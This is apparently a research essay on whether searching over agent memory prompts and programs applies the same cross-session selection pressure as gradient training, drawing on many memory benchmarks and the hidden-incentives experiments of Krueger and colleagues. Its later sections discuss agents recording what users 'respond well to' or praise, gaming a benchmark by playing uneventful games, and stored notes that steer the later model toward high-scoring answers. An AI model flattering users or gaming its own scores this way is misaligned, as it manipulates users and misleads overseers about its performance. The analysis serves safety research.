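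Suppose half the candidates use prompt A and half use prompt B, and each leaves exact copies in proportion to its score. The average score is 0.59, so w is 0.54/0.59 = 0.915 for A and 0.64/0.59 = 1.085 for B. The covariance between w and recording dates is 0.042, so the share of candidates that record dates rises from 50% to 54.2%. That increase equals the 0.025 from REINFORCE divided by the average score. In both cases, the update is proportional to the covariance between recording dates and a score measured many sessions later.

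Other selection rules favor B more strongly. MSTAR's rule for choosing parents would pick B 66% of the time, and a rule that keeps only the best candidate would raise B's share to 100% in one step. If the score came from inside the writing session, the covariance would be zero and B's share would stay at 50% on average.

Frank rewrites the covariance as the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance, and shows that the slope becomes a gradient as the candidates grow more alike. Both methods depend on that variance. If no candidate records dates, selection cannot favour recording them. If an agent in training never records a date, REINFORCE cannot learn from a run in which doing so raised the reward, and q(1 − q) is zero. In both cases, something other than selection or the gradient has to produce the first useful entry.

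### Developers who tune prompts by hand

The Price equation applies no matter who or what does the copying. A developer who writes ten prompts, runs each on LoCoMo and keeps the one with the best score gives that prompt a relative fitness of 10 and the others 0. If the winning prompt produces notes with dates, that trait has spread to every remaining candidate, even if the developer has never read the notes. *The Credit Assignment Problem* compares artificial evolution to animal breeding, in which the breeder has to decide what to breed for. A developer who selects by LoCoMo score is breeding for whatever raises that score.

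Choosing a memory package by its published score is selection too. Demski contrasts a company that promotes its best employees with consumers who choose between whole companies. The comparison illustrates an old dispute about learning systems made of many small rules. One camp tried to reward each rule separately, while the other evolved complete sets of rules that succeeded or failed together. A prompt or memory program in an outer-loop search also succeeds or fails as a whole, like one of those sets.

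Hand-tuning applies this pressure only when the developer uses scores from later sessions to decide which changes to keep. A developer who adds a date rule because a user complained, and ships it without running a benchmark, has designed for later sessions without selecting by score.

If the argument is right, a lab cannot make an agent myopic just by leaving later rewards out of its training, because later selecting the agent's prompts by their multi-session scores would reintroduce the cross-session pressure through the prompt. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found something similar in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* when they put an outer loop around learners trained only on immediate rewards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on what shapes an AI's motivations, includes a diagram of the possible consequences of an AI's actions.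 One of these is whether the cognitive pattern behind the actions keeps its influence through deployment, which both a gradient step and a developer's choice of prompt can affect.

### Who receives the later gain

Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) gives a reason for doubt by suggesting that, because learning happens in episodes, selection processes tend by default to produce systems that ignore some ways to raise their own scores.

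The main example is a network that learns to predict one item at a time. Suppose it could make the next question easier by answering the current one slightly less accurately. Training would not specifically favour this, because the gain on the next question would reinforce whichever parts of the network answered it well, including parts that had done nothing to make it easier. The parts that made the current answer less accurate would lose influence.

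A memory search avoids this problem only if each candidate's notes benefit that candidate alone. *MemEvolve* meets this condition because its candidates don't share a store. If candidates using A and B shared one store, the agents using A could look up the calendar dates that the agents using B had saved, and the 10-point gap could disappear. The agents using B would still have to write longer entries. The same could happen if a company compares ratings for several versions of an assistant while they all write to one customer database.

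Whole-run scoring also misses any benefit that comes after the run ends. A note that would first become useful after the last task in MemEvolve's batch adds nothing to its candidate's score, and Memory-R2 gives no credit beyond the end of its training histories. The two methods apply the same pressure only over the sessions that both score, so a developer comparing them should use histories of equal length.

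### Small steps, smooth spaces and many samples

Under strict conditions, selection doesn't merely share an objective with gradient descent but follows the same path. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a very simple search. It adds a small normally distributed change to every weight of a network and then accepts or rejects the result. If U is the loss (a measure of error, so lower is better), the search accepts a change ΔU with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)). It always accepts improvements, and β sets how strict it is about everything else. For small changes of size σ, the weights x move on average as

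dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x)

This is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the search rejects every change that raises the loss, it still follows the gradient's direction, but the average step size no longer depends on the gradient's magnitude. The search needs only a single network that mutates and sometimes reverts, not a population. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) extends the result to a search that makes M mutated copies of a parent and keeps the best of the group.

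EVOLVEMEM's guard and GEPA's rule that a new prompt must beat its parent resemble these accept-or-reject steps. But the equivalence holds for the average over many independent runs, and the proofs assume continuous weights, tiny random changes and a loss that is a fixed function of the weights. A prompt search satisfies none of these assumptions, because it edits text, often rewrites a page at a time, and scores candidates on small samples of questions with an agent whose answers vary. Whitelam and colleagues also say that more complicated evolutionary schemes, such as those that change a network's structure, don't correspond to simple gradient descent.

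Gradients can be used to choose between prompts even though text isn't continuous. The method that Salimans and colleagues use, in its general form, assigns probabilities to candidates and follows the gradient of the average score with respect to those probabilities. If a search draws prompt B with probability q and prompt A otherwise, the average score is 0.54 + 0.10q, which has a slope of 0.10 even though no prompt lies halfway between A and B. But the search would have to adjust q to follow that slope, and MSTAR and similar systems keep the proposer's weights fixed and change only the programs and logs it reads.

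Search's ability to take large steps is a more serious difference from gradient training. Suppose the agent could save dates in a new field that the retrieval code doesn't read. Moving the dates there lowers the score, and changing only the retrieval code has no effect. Small mutations would fail one at a time, and the gradient at the starting point wouldn't lead to the combination, but a proposer could make both changes in a single edit. Conversely, gradient training can presumably find a fine adjustment of the weights that no prompt expresses. *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* gives another example, a network with two identical submodules on which the two methods behave completely differently.

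Small samples cause a different problem. The covariance in the Price equation doesn't distinguish a date rule that raises scores from one that happens to appear alongside better retrieval. REINFORCE can also favor the second kind of rule in a small batch, but the accidental correlation disappears over many runs in which the rule and retrieval quality vary independently. A search that ends after a few dozen candidates may never separate their effects.

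The mathematics therefore supports the claim that, given two memory policies and enough trials, search and gradient training both favour the one with the higher J, for the same reason. It does not show that search is gradient descent, and the two methods may arrive at different policies.

### Proposers that read the questions

A language-model proposer that has read the failed date questions tends to add date rules, whereas random mutation has no such tendency. This tendency appears in the second term of the Price equation, E(w Δz), which Frank calls bias.

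Suppose that after selection in proportion to scores, the proposer adds the date rule to half of the remaining A prompts. The second term, which is the proposer's contribution, is then 0.5 × 0.915 × 0.5 = 0.229, more than five times the 0.042 from selection, and the share of candidates that record dates reaches 77%. The proposer moves the candidates in the same direction that gradient training would, but faster, because it can work backwards from a failed question.

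But the equation doesn't show why the proposer added the rule. A proposer that adds date rules to every memory prompt because its training data contained many prompts with such rules would produce the same 0.229. In that case, the scores had little influence on the addition of the date rule, and the same tendency could lead the proposer to add rules that don't help in later sessions.

A developer can separate these causes with two control runs. In the first, the proposer gets the same prompts but no failed questions. If date rules appear just as often, they come from the proposer's existing tendencies. In the second, the developer shuffles the scores among the candidates before selection but leaves the proposer's logs intact. This makes the covariance zero on average, so any trait that still spreads across repeated runs does so because of the proposer.

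## The case that search applies a weaker and different pressure

Search and gradient training favour the same memory policies if both get enough trials. But published memory searches test at most a few dozen candidates, give each one a single score, and leave the model's weights unchanged. On this second view, search therefore applies a much weaker cross-session pressure than gradient training does, and a different kind of pressure.

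### How much a choice among candidates can carry

Suppose a search draws N candidates independently from the same source and keeps the one with the best score. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. This limits how much more likely selection can make a rare trait. If each candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having an unusual note-taking habit, the best of 23 has it with a probability of at most 23 in 10,000, however much the habit raises the score.

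A related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, describes how far selection shifts the odds on average. For the best of N, the standard formula is

D = log N − (N − 1)/N

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound and not always the exact value. The true figure is lower if, for instance, the source often produces identical candidates, because choosing between copies changes nothing. In bits, the figures for three memory searches are:

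| | Candidates | log₂ N | Divergence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVOLVEMEM | 8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| MSTAR | up to 23 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| ALMA | 43 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The proposer builds new candidates from earlier ones, so the candidates in these searches aren't independent, and the figures describe only the final choice. Scores also influence which candidates become parents, but MSTAR's rule for picking parents favors high scores only weakly. If the scores in its pool had a standard deviation of 0.1, each pick would carry about a third of a bit, and 20 picks about six bits.

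Reinforcement learning gets more information from its results than search does. For illustration, a run of 200 updates, each using 128 pass-or-fail conversations, produces 25,600 results worth up to one bit each, and any of them can change the weights slightly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning that may move at most Δ from the starting model, and matches the two by setting n = exp(Δ). By that formula, matching a training run with a Δ of 10 would take about 22,000 candidates.

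The comparison is loose, because training shifts the odds of individual outputs while search shifts the odds of whole prompts or programs. One bit of selection between prompts can therefore affect many outputs. For example, choosing the dentist example's date rule over the plainer prompt takes one bit, and it changes how the agent records every date from then on.

The main reply is that the final choice carries only a small part of the information a search gets from its trials, because the proposer reads the results before writing the next candidate. MSTAR's proposer is given two failed questions, each with up to 3,000 characters of text from the store. The proposer in *MoMHa* (2026), a coding agent, reads about 82 files per candidate, including earlier programs, scores for each example and logs of what the model did. Most of this text is irrelevant, but it can still affect the next candidate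 by far more than five bits. In a memory benchmark, the logs record failures in later sessions, so edits made in response to them also apply cross-session pressure.

Several groups have tested how much the logs help by withholding them. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a search over the code around a text classifier reached 56.7 with full logs and 41.3 when the proposer saw only scores. Summaries of the logs didn't help (38.7). In *EMHO* (2026), a similar search for agents that navigate an environment scored 76.7 with logs and a history of earlier revisions, 70.0 without the logs, 66.7 without the history and 63.3 with neither. These four scores were measured on the same tasks used for the search.

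Liu and colleagues replaced EVOLVEMEM's diagnosis with random changes to the settings, and F1 fell from 54.3 to 44.7. However, they report an F1 of 52.3 with self-evolution removed. Random search has no obvious reason to do so much worse than no search, so this result deserves less weight.

MSTAR's results allow a rough estimate of how much of the search's gain comes from choosing the best of many programs. Pan and colleagues had the proposer's model write five LoCoMo programs from a task description and a few examples, without any search. These averaged 0.227, with a standard deviation of 0.061. If such scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 23 would average about 0.34, whereas MSTAR's full searches averaged 0.421. Choice alone could therefore explain somewhat over half of the search's gain over a single attempt, provided the scores contained no noise. The rest would have to come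 from reading logs and building on earlier programs. The few bits of information in the final choice may therefore matter more than the reply suggests, though they are not the only source of pressure.

### Tracing a failure to an entry

A candidate's single score can't show which memory writes helped. REINFORCE also starts from one score per run, but over thousands of runs it can separate the useful writes from the rest, which a search over 23 programs can't do.

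Search instead assigns credit in words. Liu and colleagues prompt the proposer to sort failures into facts that were never stored, facts that retrieval missed, and wrong answers given despite good evidence. In the run that included the camping question, the proposer's diagnosis identified the confusion with the meteor shower and included a request for more concrete detail in the entries, a criticism of how the agent had written them.

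In the household game ALFWorld, the early edits by MSTAR's proposer had the agent fill in a structured record of objects, locations and changes of state. The best program for unfamiliar rooms has eight fields per entry, including the target object, a useful action and a "failure mode". People can read these edits to see what the agent is being told to record, unlike gradient updates.

But a proposer can trace only what appears in its evidence. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) searched over the harness of a travel-planning agent, meaning the prompts, tools and code around its model. They separated process failures, such as looping or running out of steps, from content failures, in which the agent delivers a poor plan. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the search cut process failures from 64% of attempts to 37%, but content failures rose from 10% to 28%,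 as attempts that used to loop now ended in poor plans.

Tian and colleagues attribute this to the evidence given to the proposer, writing that "the loop optimises what it can see". That evidence began with statistics on the harness's own checks and did not tally the scorer's reasons for marking plans down.

The same limit should apply to memory writes, although travel planning doesn't test memory across sessions. When the system fails a question about the dentist, a missing date is obvious from the log. It is much harder to see that an entry's wording made a correct answer slightly less likely, and the log contains nothing about entries that no question touched. Credit assignment in words is therefore better at finding large, nameable faults than small ones, whereas gradient training can accumulate small effects over many runs.

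### What a fixed model can do

Because the weights stay fixed, search can use only abilities the model already has. It may help the model solve reliably what it used to solve only occasionally, which researchers call elicitation, without enabling it to solve new tasks. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elicitation or Expansion?* by giving agents many attempts at every task and measuring both how often they succeeded and how many tasks they solved at least once.

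One test was LawBench, where the model predicts the criminal charges in a case. The search produced a harness that built a memory from labelled examples and looked up relevant ones for each new case. On 100 cases, GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt accuracy rose by 25.1 percentage points, but the number of cases it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53 to 56. Of the 25.1 points, 21.0 came from cases that the original system had solved at least once.

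Kim and colleagues ran a further search on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, and concentrated it on hard questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 56.9% with the first search to 59.3%, while the share solved at least once in 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%.

These results separate search from gradient training only if gradient training does more than search, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Kim and colleagues describe some studies in which the advantage of reinforcement learning also shrinks or reverses when the untrained model gets many attempts, and others in which training broadens the range of tasks a model can solve, for example when it uses tools.

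Elicitation alone may also be enough for cross-session pressure to have an effect. A current model can already follow an instruction to note which replies a user rated highly. If it would note them unprompted in one session out of a hundred, a prompt that makes it do so every time greatly changes its behaviour without teaching it anything. The fixed-weights argument is much stronger for memory writes that require a skill the model lacks.

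Code can also add behaviour of its own. One HotpotQA question asked for the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original program repeated the question as its second search and never found the page on George Litto in 128 attempts. The improved program searched for the name it had just found, reached the page in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122. A memory store similarly gives an agent access to facts from earlier sessions that it could not otherwise see.

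Code can even write part of an entry. MSTAR's ALFWorld program classifies "rinse" and "wash" as "clean", and it copies the target object from the raw record if the agent leaves that field blank.

Pan and colleagues tried changing only one part of the LoCoMo program at a time. F1 was 0.353 with fixed instructions and evolving code, and 0.256 with fixed code and evolving instructions. The simple chunk-storing program that supplied the fixed code also scored 0.256. That program saves the raw text and ignores the entry the agent fills in, so new instructions about what to save could not have changed what was stored. The lack of improvement is therefore little evidence of how much instructions can change memory writes.

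Search leaves the weights fixed, so its effects are easier to undo. If a developer deletes a prompt found by search, the model goes back to its earlier habits, whereas a trained habit stays in the weights. That difference can disappear if the developer later trains on the transcripts. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned two models on successful attempts made with the improved harness, then put the models back in the original one. Both still scored 0.13 higher on unseen tasks than before training. On a web-browsing benchmark, where the harness had helped by showing the model two pages of history instead of one, training on the transcripts added nothing. Note-taking is something the model does, so it is more like the first case. It could enter the weights through ordinary fine-tuning, even if no reward in that training came from a later session.

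### What a reader can learn from a prompt or program

A developer can read a prompt found by search and see the instruction for an agent to save facts useful for question answering, but nobody can read a change to billions of weights that way. Being able to read the prompt gives people a chance to notice what the search selected and remove it, though it doesn't make the pressure any weaker.

Kim and colleagues found a fault in their improved harness by reading its code. The harness chose a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. For a long list of short labels, it chose one that allowed several answers separated by semicolons, which suits LawBench because a case can involve several charges. When they moved the harness to Banking77, a set of customer queries with exactly one correct label each, it used the same prompt. The model gave two labels for "I need a new card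 and I live in the United States" and got the question wrong.

The example also shows why readable code isn't enough. Nothing in the rule looks wrong, and it causes errors only when the prompt and the model are combined with a new kind of data. Kim and colleagues explained the drop after they had measured it, and a reader who saw the rule beforehand might well have approved it.

Long programs are also harder to inspect. MSTAR's best programs range from 276 to 1,184 lines, and the longest, for legal questions, has 22 fields per entry. Xiong and colleagues had people check ALMA's designs for harmful actions such as prompt injection (text that hijacks a model's instructions), and write that larger systems will need systematic inspection, perhaps by AI as well as people.

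Even a short program leaves much of the memory policy in the weights. If it includes an instruction to save "useful" facts, which facts get saved depends on the model. When Pan and colleagues ran the same LoCoMo program with different models, it beat the chunk-storing program by 0.203 with GPT-5.4 Mini but by only 0.059 with DeepSeek-V3.2. The model also writes the queries and answers, so the difference doesn't come from the saved entries alone, but a reader would not have predicted it from the program's 425 lines.

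In most of these systems, the memory entries are ordinary text whether the developer used search or gradient training. Search's advantage in readability therefore applies to understanding the policy, and much less to checking what the agent has saved.

### Broad rules or finely tuned entries

If search applies a weaker and different pressure, it should produce broad rules about what to write and leave the details of individual entries much as the model would have written them. A rule about dates affects every question about time, so it can noticeably change the average score, and a proposer can state it after reading one failure. Rewording a single entry usually affects one question at most. Settling twenty independent yes-or-no choices about wording would take 20 bits of information, and MSTAR's final choice provides fewer than five.

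If search and gradient training apply the same pressure, both should favour any difference in writing that raises later scores, given enough trials, even a phrase that happens to suit the model answering the questions.

The published programs look more like broad rules. MSTAR's LoCoMo program has fields for people, activities and key facts, and its programs for medical questions save signs of urgency, patient details and safety notes relevant to the grading criteria. The safety notes show that a broad rule can still be tailored to the grading criteria. A proposer could also produce narrow rules by copying details from the failed questions it has read, and such rules would count against the prediction.

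A direct test would take a searched policy and a trained policy with equal scores and have another model reword every stored entry without changing its facts. Retrieval would have to return the same entries as before, so that only the wording differed. If search selects broad rules, the searched policy's score should barely drop, while the trained policy's score should drop by whatever it had gained from fine-tuned wording. If both scores drop by the same amount, the limits on search matter less than this view implies.

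## The case that the benchmark decides what is selected

Search and gradient training can favour a memory write only for effects that change the score. Suppose an entry helps an agent win a user's trust, but the score comes from questions about a conversation written in full before the test began. Trust can't affect that score, so neither method can favour the entry for earning trust. On the third view, anyone who wants to know what kind of memory a process will produce should therefore look at the benchmark before the algorithm.

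### Paths from a memory write to a score

In LoCoMo or LongMemEval, an entry the agent saves can affect the score only if the retrieval code returns it when a question arrives and the answering model reads it. The whole conversation is written in advance, so the agent's notes can't annoy the user or lead the user to say more.

Let M_t be the store at the start of session t, x_t what happens in that session, and U the memory policy's rule for updating the store:

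M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t)

In a fixed-transcript benchmark, the session x_t is the same whatever the memory store M_t contains, but in an interactive test the agent acts on what it reads in M_t, so x_t depends on M_t. An entry can then matter by staying in the store until a question needs it, or by changing a session from which the agent writes further entries.

Suppose the dentist example were interactive. In session 7 the user asks the agent to book a meeting on the afternoon of 29 May. The agent finds its note of the appointment and mentions the clash, and the user replies that the dentist has just cancelled. Without that note, the agent might never have heard about the cancellation. In LoCoMo, the user can say this only if the script already includes it.

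The entry "this user rates replies higher when they contain praise" could work in the same way if the score were a rating. On LoCoMo, it would leave the score unchanged or lower it slightly by taking up space among the retrieved entries. This holds for both REINFORCE and prompt search, because both respond to the covariance between a habit of writing certain entries and the score.

A lab could therefore run reinforcement learning on prewritten conversations for months without selecting for the ability to win users over. A developer who tries four prompts on live users and keeps the one with the best ratings does select for it, even without gradient updates. This suggests that what is selected depends more on the benchmark than on the training method.

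### ALMA's two phases

The games in ALMA, Xiong and colleagues' search over memory programs, fall between these cases. ALMA tests each memory design in two phases. In the collection phase, the agent plays a set of games without access to its memory, and the design turns the logs into memory entries. In the deployment phase, the agent plays other games with those entries available, and its success rate is the design's score.

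Xiong and colleagues write of the collection phase that "The goal of this phase is not task success", and nothing the agent achieves during it counts towards the score. The memory entries a design writes can help it only in later games, so any pressure ALMA puts on what a design writes is entirely cross-session.

But the benchmark can only reward effects that don't extend very far. The agent collects its game logs without memory, so the logs are in effect fixed, and no entry can influence the experience that later entries describe.

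Deployment has a static mode and a dynamic mode. In static mode, the store stays as it was at the end of collection. A note about where mugs usually are can still change which cupboards the agent opens, and so whether it wins. In dynamic mode, the design updates the store from each game's log and uses the new version in the next game, so the note's effect on one game can carry over into later ones.

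Xiong and colleagues used only static mode during the search, to reduce variance. In dynamic mode, early luck can affect everything that follows, so two runs of the same design may produce very different results. They also ran each deployment phase three times and averaged the results.

A search in dynamic mode could favour notes that make the agent's later experience more informative. For example, the note "nobody has checked the fridge yet" may not help win the next game, but it could lead the agent to look there and record what it finds. Static mode does not reward notes for prompting this kind of exploration. It also hides the risk that a wrong note can produce a failed game whose log seems to confirm the note.

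Xiong and colleagues tested a finished design in dynamic mode. With GPT-5-mini as the player, it scored 84.1% on unfamiliar ALFWorld household tasks, ahead of every human-designed system they compared it with. A design chosen in static mode can therefore work well in dynamic mode, but this test doesn't show which design they would have selected by searching in dynamic mode.

Other searches do let entries affect later experience. In *MemEvolve*, an entry from one web-research task can change how the agent handles the next task and what it saves from that task. *MemScope* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) goes further by repairing the memory code while the agent works through a sequence of tasks. If accuracy falls more than five points below its earlier best on the same tasks, a second agent inspects the logs, the store and the code, and edits a small part of the code. The store remains after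 the edit, so the new code can benefit from entries that the old code wrote.

For the final comparison on ALFWorld, Su and colleagues started the original and repaired versions with separate empty stores and had both learn from the same sequence of tasks. The original then succeeded on 50.75% of unseen tasks and the repaired version on 71.64%. However, MemScope installs any edit that passes technical checks, without first testing whether the edit raises the score. The score mainly determines when a repair happens, and the repairing agent decides what to change.

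### Tests in which memory changes what happens next

Wang and colleagues' EvoMemBench separates memory within one attempt at a task from memory carried between attempts, and memory for knowledge from memory for action. In the tests of memory carried between attempts, the agent updates its memory store after each attempt and uses it in the next. These tests cover tool use, web search, ALFWorld and questions about new material.

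Wang and colleagues built EvoMemBench to compare existing methods and did not use it to search for new ones, but they did include MemEvolve in the comparison. On the tests of action across attempts, MemEvolve had the second-worst average rank of 13 memory methods. On xbench-DeepSearch, it solved 73% of tasks, while the same model without memory solved 74%. The MemEvolve paper had reported a gain of five points on xbench-DeepSearch with a different model.

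*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that depend on each other, whereas in a sequence of separate tasks, what the agent does in one doesn't alter the next task itself. For example, an agent that bought a camera body in one session needs to know which body it bought to choose a lens that fits it in another. The benchmark has 701 such tasks, including travel plans for groups that grow one person at a time and mathematical results that build on earlier lemmas. A memory entry can change what the agent buys, and that purchase limits what the agent can sensibly do later.

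He et al. tested existing systems on MemoryArena and reported no search. A search would have been hard with the models they used. Every method had a success rate of 0.00 on the group travel tasks, so a search that counted only complete success could not have distinguished between them. Partial credit would have helped, since partial-credit scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.62.

*Harness the Memory* (2026) reports a similar problem with Qwen3-8B, a small model. The two best kinds of memory store solved 9 and 8 of the 40 mathematics tasks, and the benchmark's own keyword search solved 6. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance. A benchmark may let memory affect the score in many ways and still exert little selection pressure if nearly every candidate fails.

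Neither benchmark includes a person who reacts to the agent. In *AMemGym*, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to play users who respond to the assistant. They prepared each user's profile, changes in circumstances and opening lines in advance, and left the rest of the conversation open. After each stretch of conversation, the assistant answers multiple-choice questions whose correct answers depend on the user's current situation.

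Cheng and colleagues compared ten memory set-ups in live conversation with the simulated users and on transcripts recorded beforehand. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect knowledge of the user. The set-up that scored highest in live conversation, at 0.291, came fourth on the transcripts. A developer choosing by transcript score would have picked a set-up that scored 0.275 live, which is 0.016 lower. The two set-ups differed only in whether they retrieved 30 entries or 10, so the wrong choice would have affected how the system reads from its memory store, not how it writes to it.

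The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory on the conversation. The transcripts came from conversations with GPT-4.1, while the memory set-ups ran on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The two models give different replies even with identical notes, and that alone could change the ranking.

AMemGym is an exception among the interactive tests with simulated people because Cheng and colleagues also used it to try to improve a memory prompt. A language model read feedback and rewrote the prompt over several cycles. The score rose from 0.172 to 0.197, whether the feedback contained only the test questions or also included the assistant's answers and the correct ones. The procedure passes each new prompt to the next cycle without checking that it beats the old one, so the experiment tests how well the model rewrites prompts more than it tests selection.

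In AMemGym, the users' circumstances follow a plan regardless of what the assistant does. An assistant can learn more by asking good follow-up questions, but it cannot change what the user wants or raise its score by being liked. The benchmark therefore still rewards knowing the user accurately.

| Test | What an entry can change | Searches over memory policies |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Answers to later questions | EVOLVEMEM, Omni-SimpleMem, MSTAR |
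| ALMA's games in static mode | Actions in a later game | ALMA |
| Task sequences with a growing store | Actions in later tasks, and entries about them | MemEvolve, MemScope |
| MemoryArena | Purchases, plans and results that later sessions build on | None reported |
| AMemGym | The conversation with a simulated user, but not the user's circumstances | One prompt, rewritten from feedback |

Interaction can also let an agent raise its score in ways the benchmark's designers didn't want. *EMemBench* (2026) generates its questions from the agent's route through a game. In principle, an agent could score better by playing an uneventful game, since it would have less to remember.

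### Keeping the version that users prefer

In live deployment, users respond to what the agent has stored, and they can leave. A company might test the memory prompt "save important facts about the user" on some users and a version that adds "and note what the user responds well to" on others. With the longer prompt, the agent might record that one user likes short answers and another likes praise. If more people continue using the assistant with the longer prompt, the company keeps that prompt.

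MSTAR, ALMA and the other published searches score their candidates on benchmarks, so there is little direct evidence on this case. But companies could detect much smaller effects than those searches can. Suppose 60% of users return after a month with the shorter prompt and 62% with the longer one. By the standard formula, a trial with about 9,300 users per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The choice still carries only one bit, but it can reflect a real difference of two points, which MSTAR's 25 questions would be too few to detect.

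Retention would also favour the dentist entry, so the company couldn't distinguish it from a flattering entry by the retention figure alone. The company would have to read the prompts and a sample of what the agent saved.

A user trial, like a benchmark search, gives a version no credit for memory entries that become useful only after the trial ends. If users switch versions but keep their memory stores, the new version wrongly gets credit for useful entries the old one wrote.

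### Agents that keep everything

Some agents barely have to decide what to save. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) describes GrepMem, which automatically appends every message, tool call, tool result and summary to a plain text file. When the agent needs something, it searches the file with a tool modelled on grep, a program that finds lines matching a pattern.

In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a blog post from the vendor Hatchery, Kumar (2026) reports that an agent searching its own event log matches or beats specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks. A vendor has an interest in that result, but academic papers report similar findings. In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left chat logs unmodified and let GPT-4o-mini search them by keyword for up to four rounds. This method averaged 58.2 on six tests, against 53.2 for the best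 system that organizes the history beforehand, though they took the competitors' scores from an earlier paper. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) compares plain retrieval over raw text with a dozen memory systems and also concludes that it is stronger than many researchers thought.

Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, tested the claim with both weak and strong models on one LoCoMo conversation with 152 questions:

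| | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which extracts facts in advance | 78% | 95% |
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 74% | 95% |
| Pi, a coding agent searching the raw file | 63% | 99% |

Most of Pi's lead with Opus 5.5 came from photo captions that only the coding agents could read. On the 88 questions that didn't involve photos, Pi scored 100%, and Mem0 and the full conversation each scored 99%. The raw log did at least as well as extracted facts with a strong model, but clearly worse with a weak one.

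Peng also had each model answer from stores that other models had written. In Zep, a system that organizes facts in a graph, Opus 5.5 answered 87% of the questions correctly from a store it had built itself, but only 45% from one built by GPT-4o-mini. Opus 5.5 couldn't make up for what GPT-4o-mini had left out. In systems that select what to store, that selection matters a great deal, and keeping the full log avoids the problem.

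The number of tokens used in searching varies widely. Pi with Opus 5.5 read about 10,000 tokens per question, roughly a third of what it took to read the whole conversation. But in *LMEB* (2026), an agent using grep on LoCoMo needed an average of 80,300 tokens for a question about one fact and 208,600 for a question that combined several. That is roughly 4 and 10 times the length of an average LoCoMo conversation, so the agent would have used fewer tokens by reading everything once. Reading everything isn't possible for histories of millions of tokens, and developers may still want condensed notes. Kumar's own proposal adds a hierarchy of derived views on top of the log, and someone or something has to decide what goes into them.

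With a full log, selection can still act on how the agent searches and on what it says, because its replies go into the log too. An agent can leave information for its later self by mentioning it in a reply. A fixed transcript rules this out, since the agent under test doesn't write the replies. In live use, every message remains a possible memory write even after the separate write step is removed.

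### Entries that steer the later model

When transcripts are fixed, a memory system can affect the score only through the entries it retrieves, but those entries can do more than supply accurate facts. They become part of the answering model's prompt, and the model may follow instructions in them. For example, the entry "give times in the form 29 May at 4 pm" contains no fact about the user, but it could raise the score on LoCoMo because token F1 is higher for answers worded like the reference. An instruction to decline whenever the notes don't contain the answer could help with the adversarial questions.

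Stored advice to the later model is often useful. ALMA's designs for Baba Is AI store strategies, which are instructions to the next player, and MSTAR's programs can include standing advice for every prompt. But although a fixed transcript prevents the agent from influencing people, the agent can still influence its own later behaviour, and the benchmark rewards any stored text that gets the later model to produce high-scoring answers. A developer could measure how much a policy found by search relies on such text by deleting every memory entry that doesn't state a fact from the conversation, then asking the questions again.

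### Choosing on one test and deploying in another

The benchmark determines which effects selection can reward, but the chosen policy may have other effects when used outside the benchmark. MSTAR's LoCoMo program has the agent keep detailed records, which during the search could only help answer questions. With a live user, the same records could help an agent work out what that user likes to hear, though nothing in the search favoured that use.

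Good results on one kind of test are also weak evidence of good results on another. In a study by He and colleagues, agents with near-perfect scores on benchmarks like LoCoMo did poorly on MemoryArena, where the best average success rate was 20%. This is evidence that useful skills don't always carry over. It doesn't show whether unwanted habits do, and those may need less skill.

Developers also adjust a memory policy after launch. If they keep the changes that raise ratings, they start selecting on live users at that point, whatever benchmark they used before.

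## Experiments in which an outer loop overrode a short-sighted learner

Selection can favour behaviour that pays off later even while training works against it. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues trained simple learners with gradient methods that gave credit only for the present step, and added an outer loop that copied the better performers over the worse ones. With the outer loop, learners often gave up reward on one step to get more on the next. This appears to be the first experimental demonstration of the effect. (Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, had presented an earlier version at a 2019 workshop on machine-learning safety.)

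Krueger and colleagues studied auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's incoming data caused by the learner's own behaviour. Snowfall changes the data that a crash predictor trained in summer receives, but that shift isn't auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause the snow. A collision alarm that works well does change its own data, because drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen, but this shift is welcome. Krueger and colleagues worried about cases like a news recommender that developers score on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

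Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would raise the score. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner that, given unlimited capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" from one that wouldn't. The incentive to record a dentist's appointment is present but hidden for an agent trained only on rewards within each session. A weak or unlucky learner may also fail to act on a revealed incentive, so they made their tests simple enough to rule that out.

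### Population-based training

Most of these tests used the outer loop from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017). The method trains many networks side by side by gradient descent, each with its own hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. After a fixed interval, the outer loop ranks the networks. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, every network in the bottom 20% receives the weights and hyperparameters of one in the top 20%. The outer loop then changes the hyperparameters slightly at random, and gradient training resumes.

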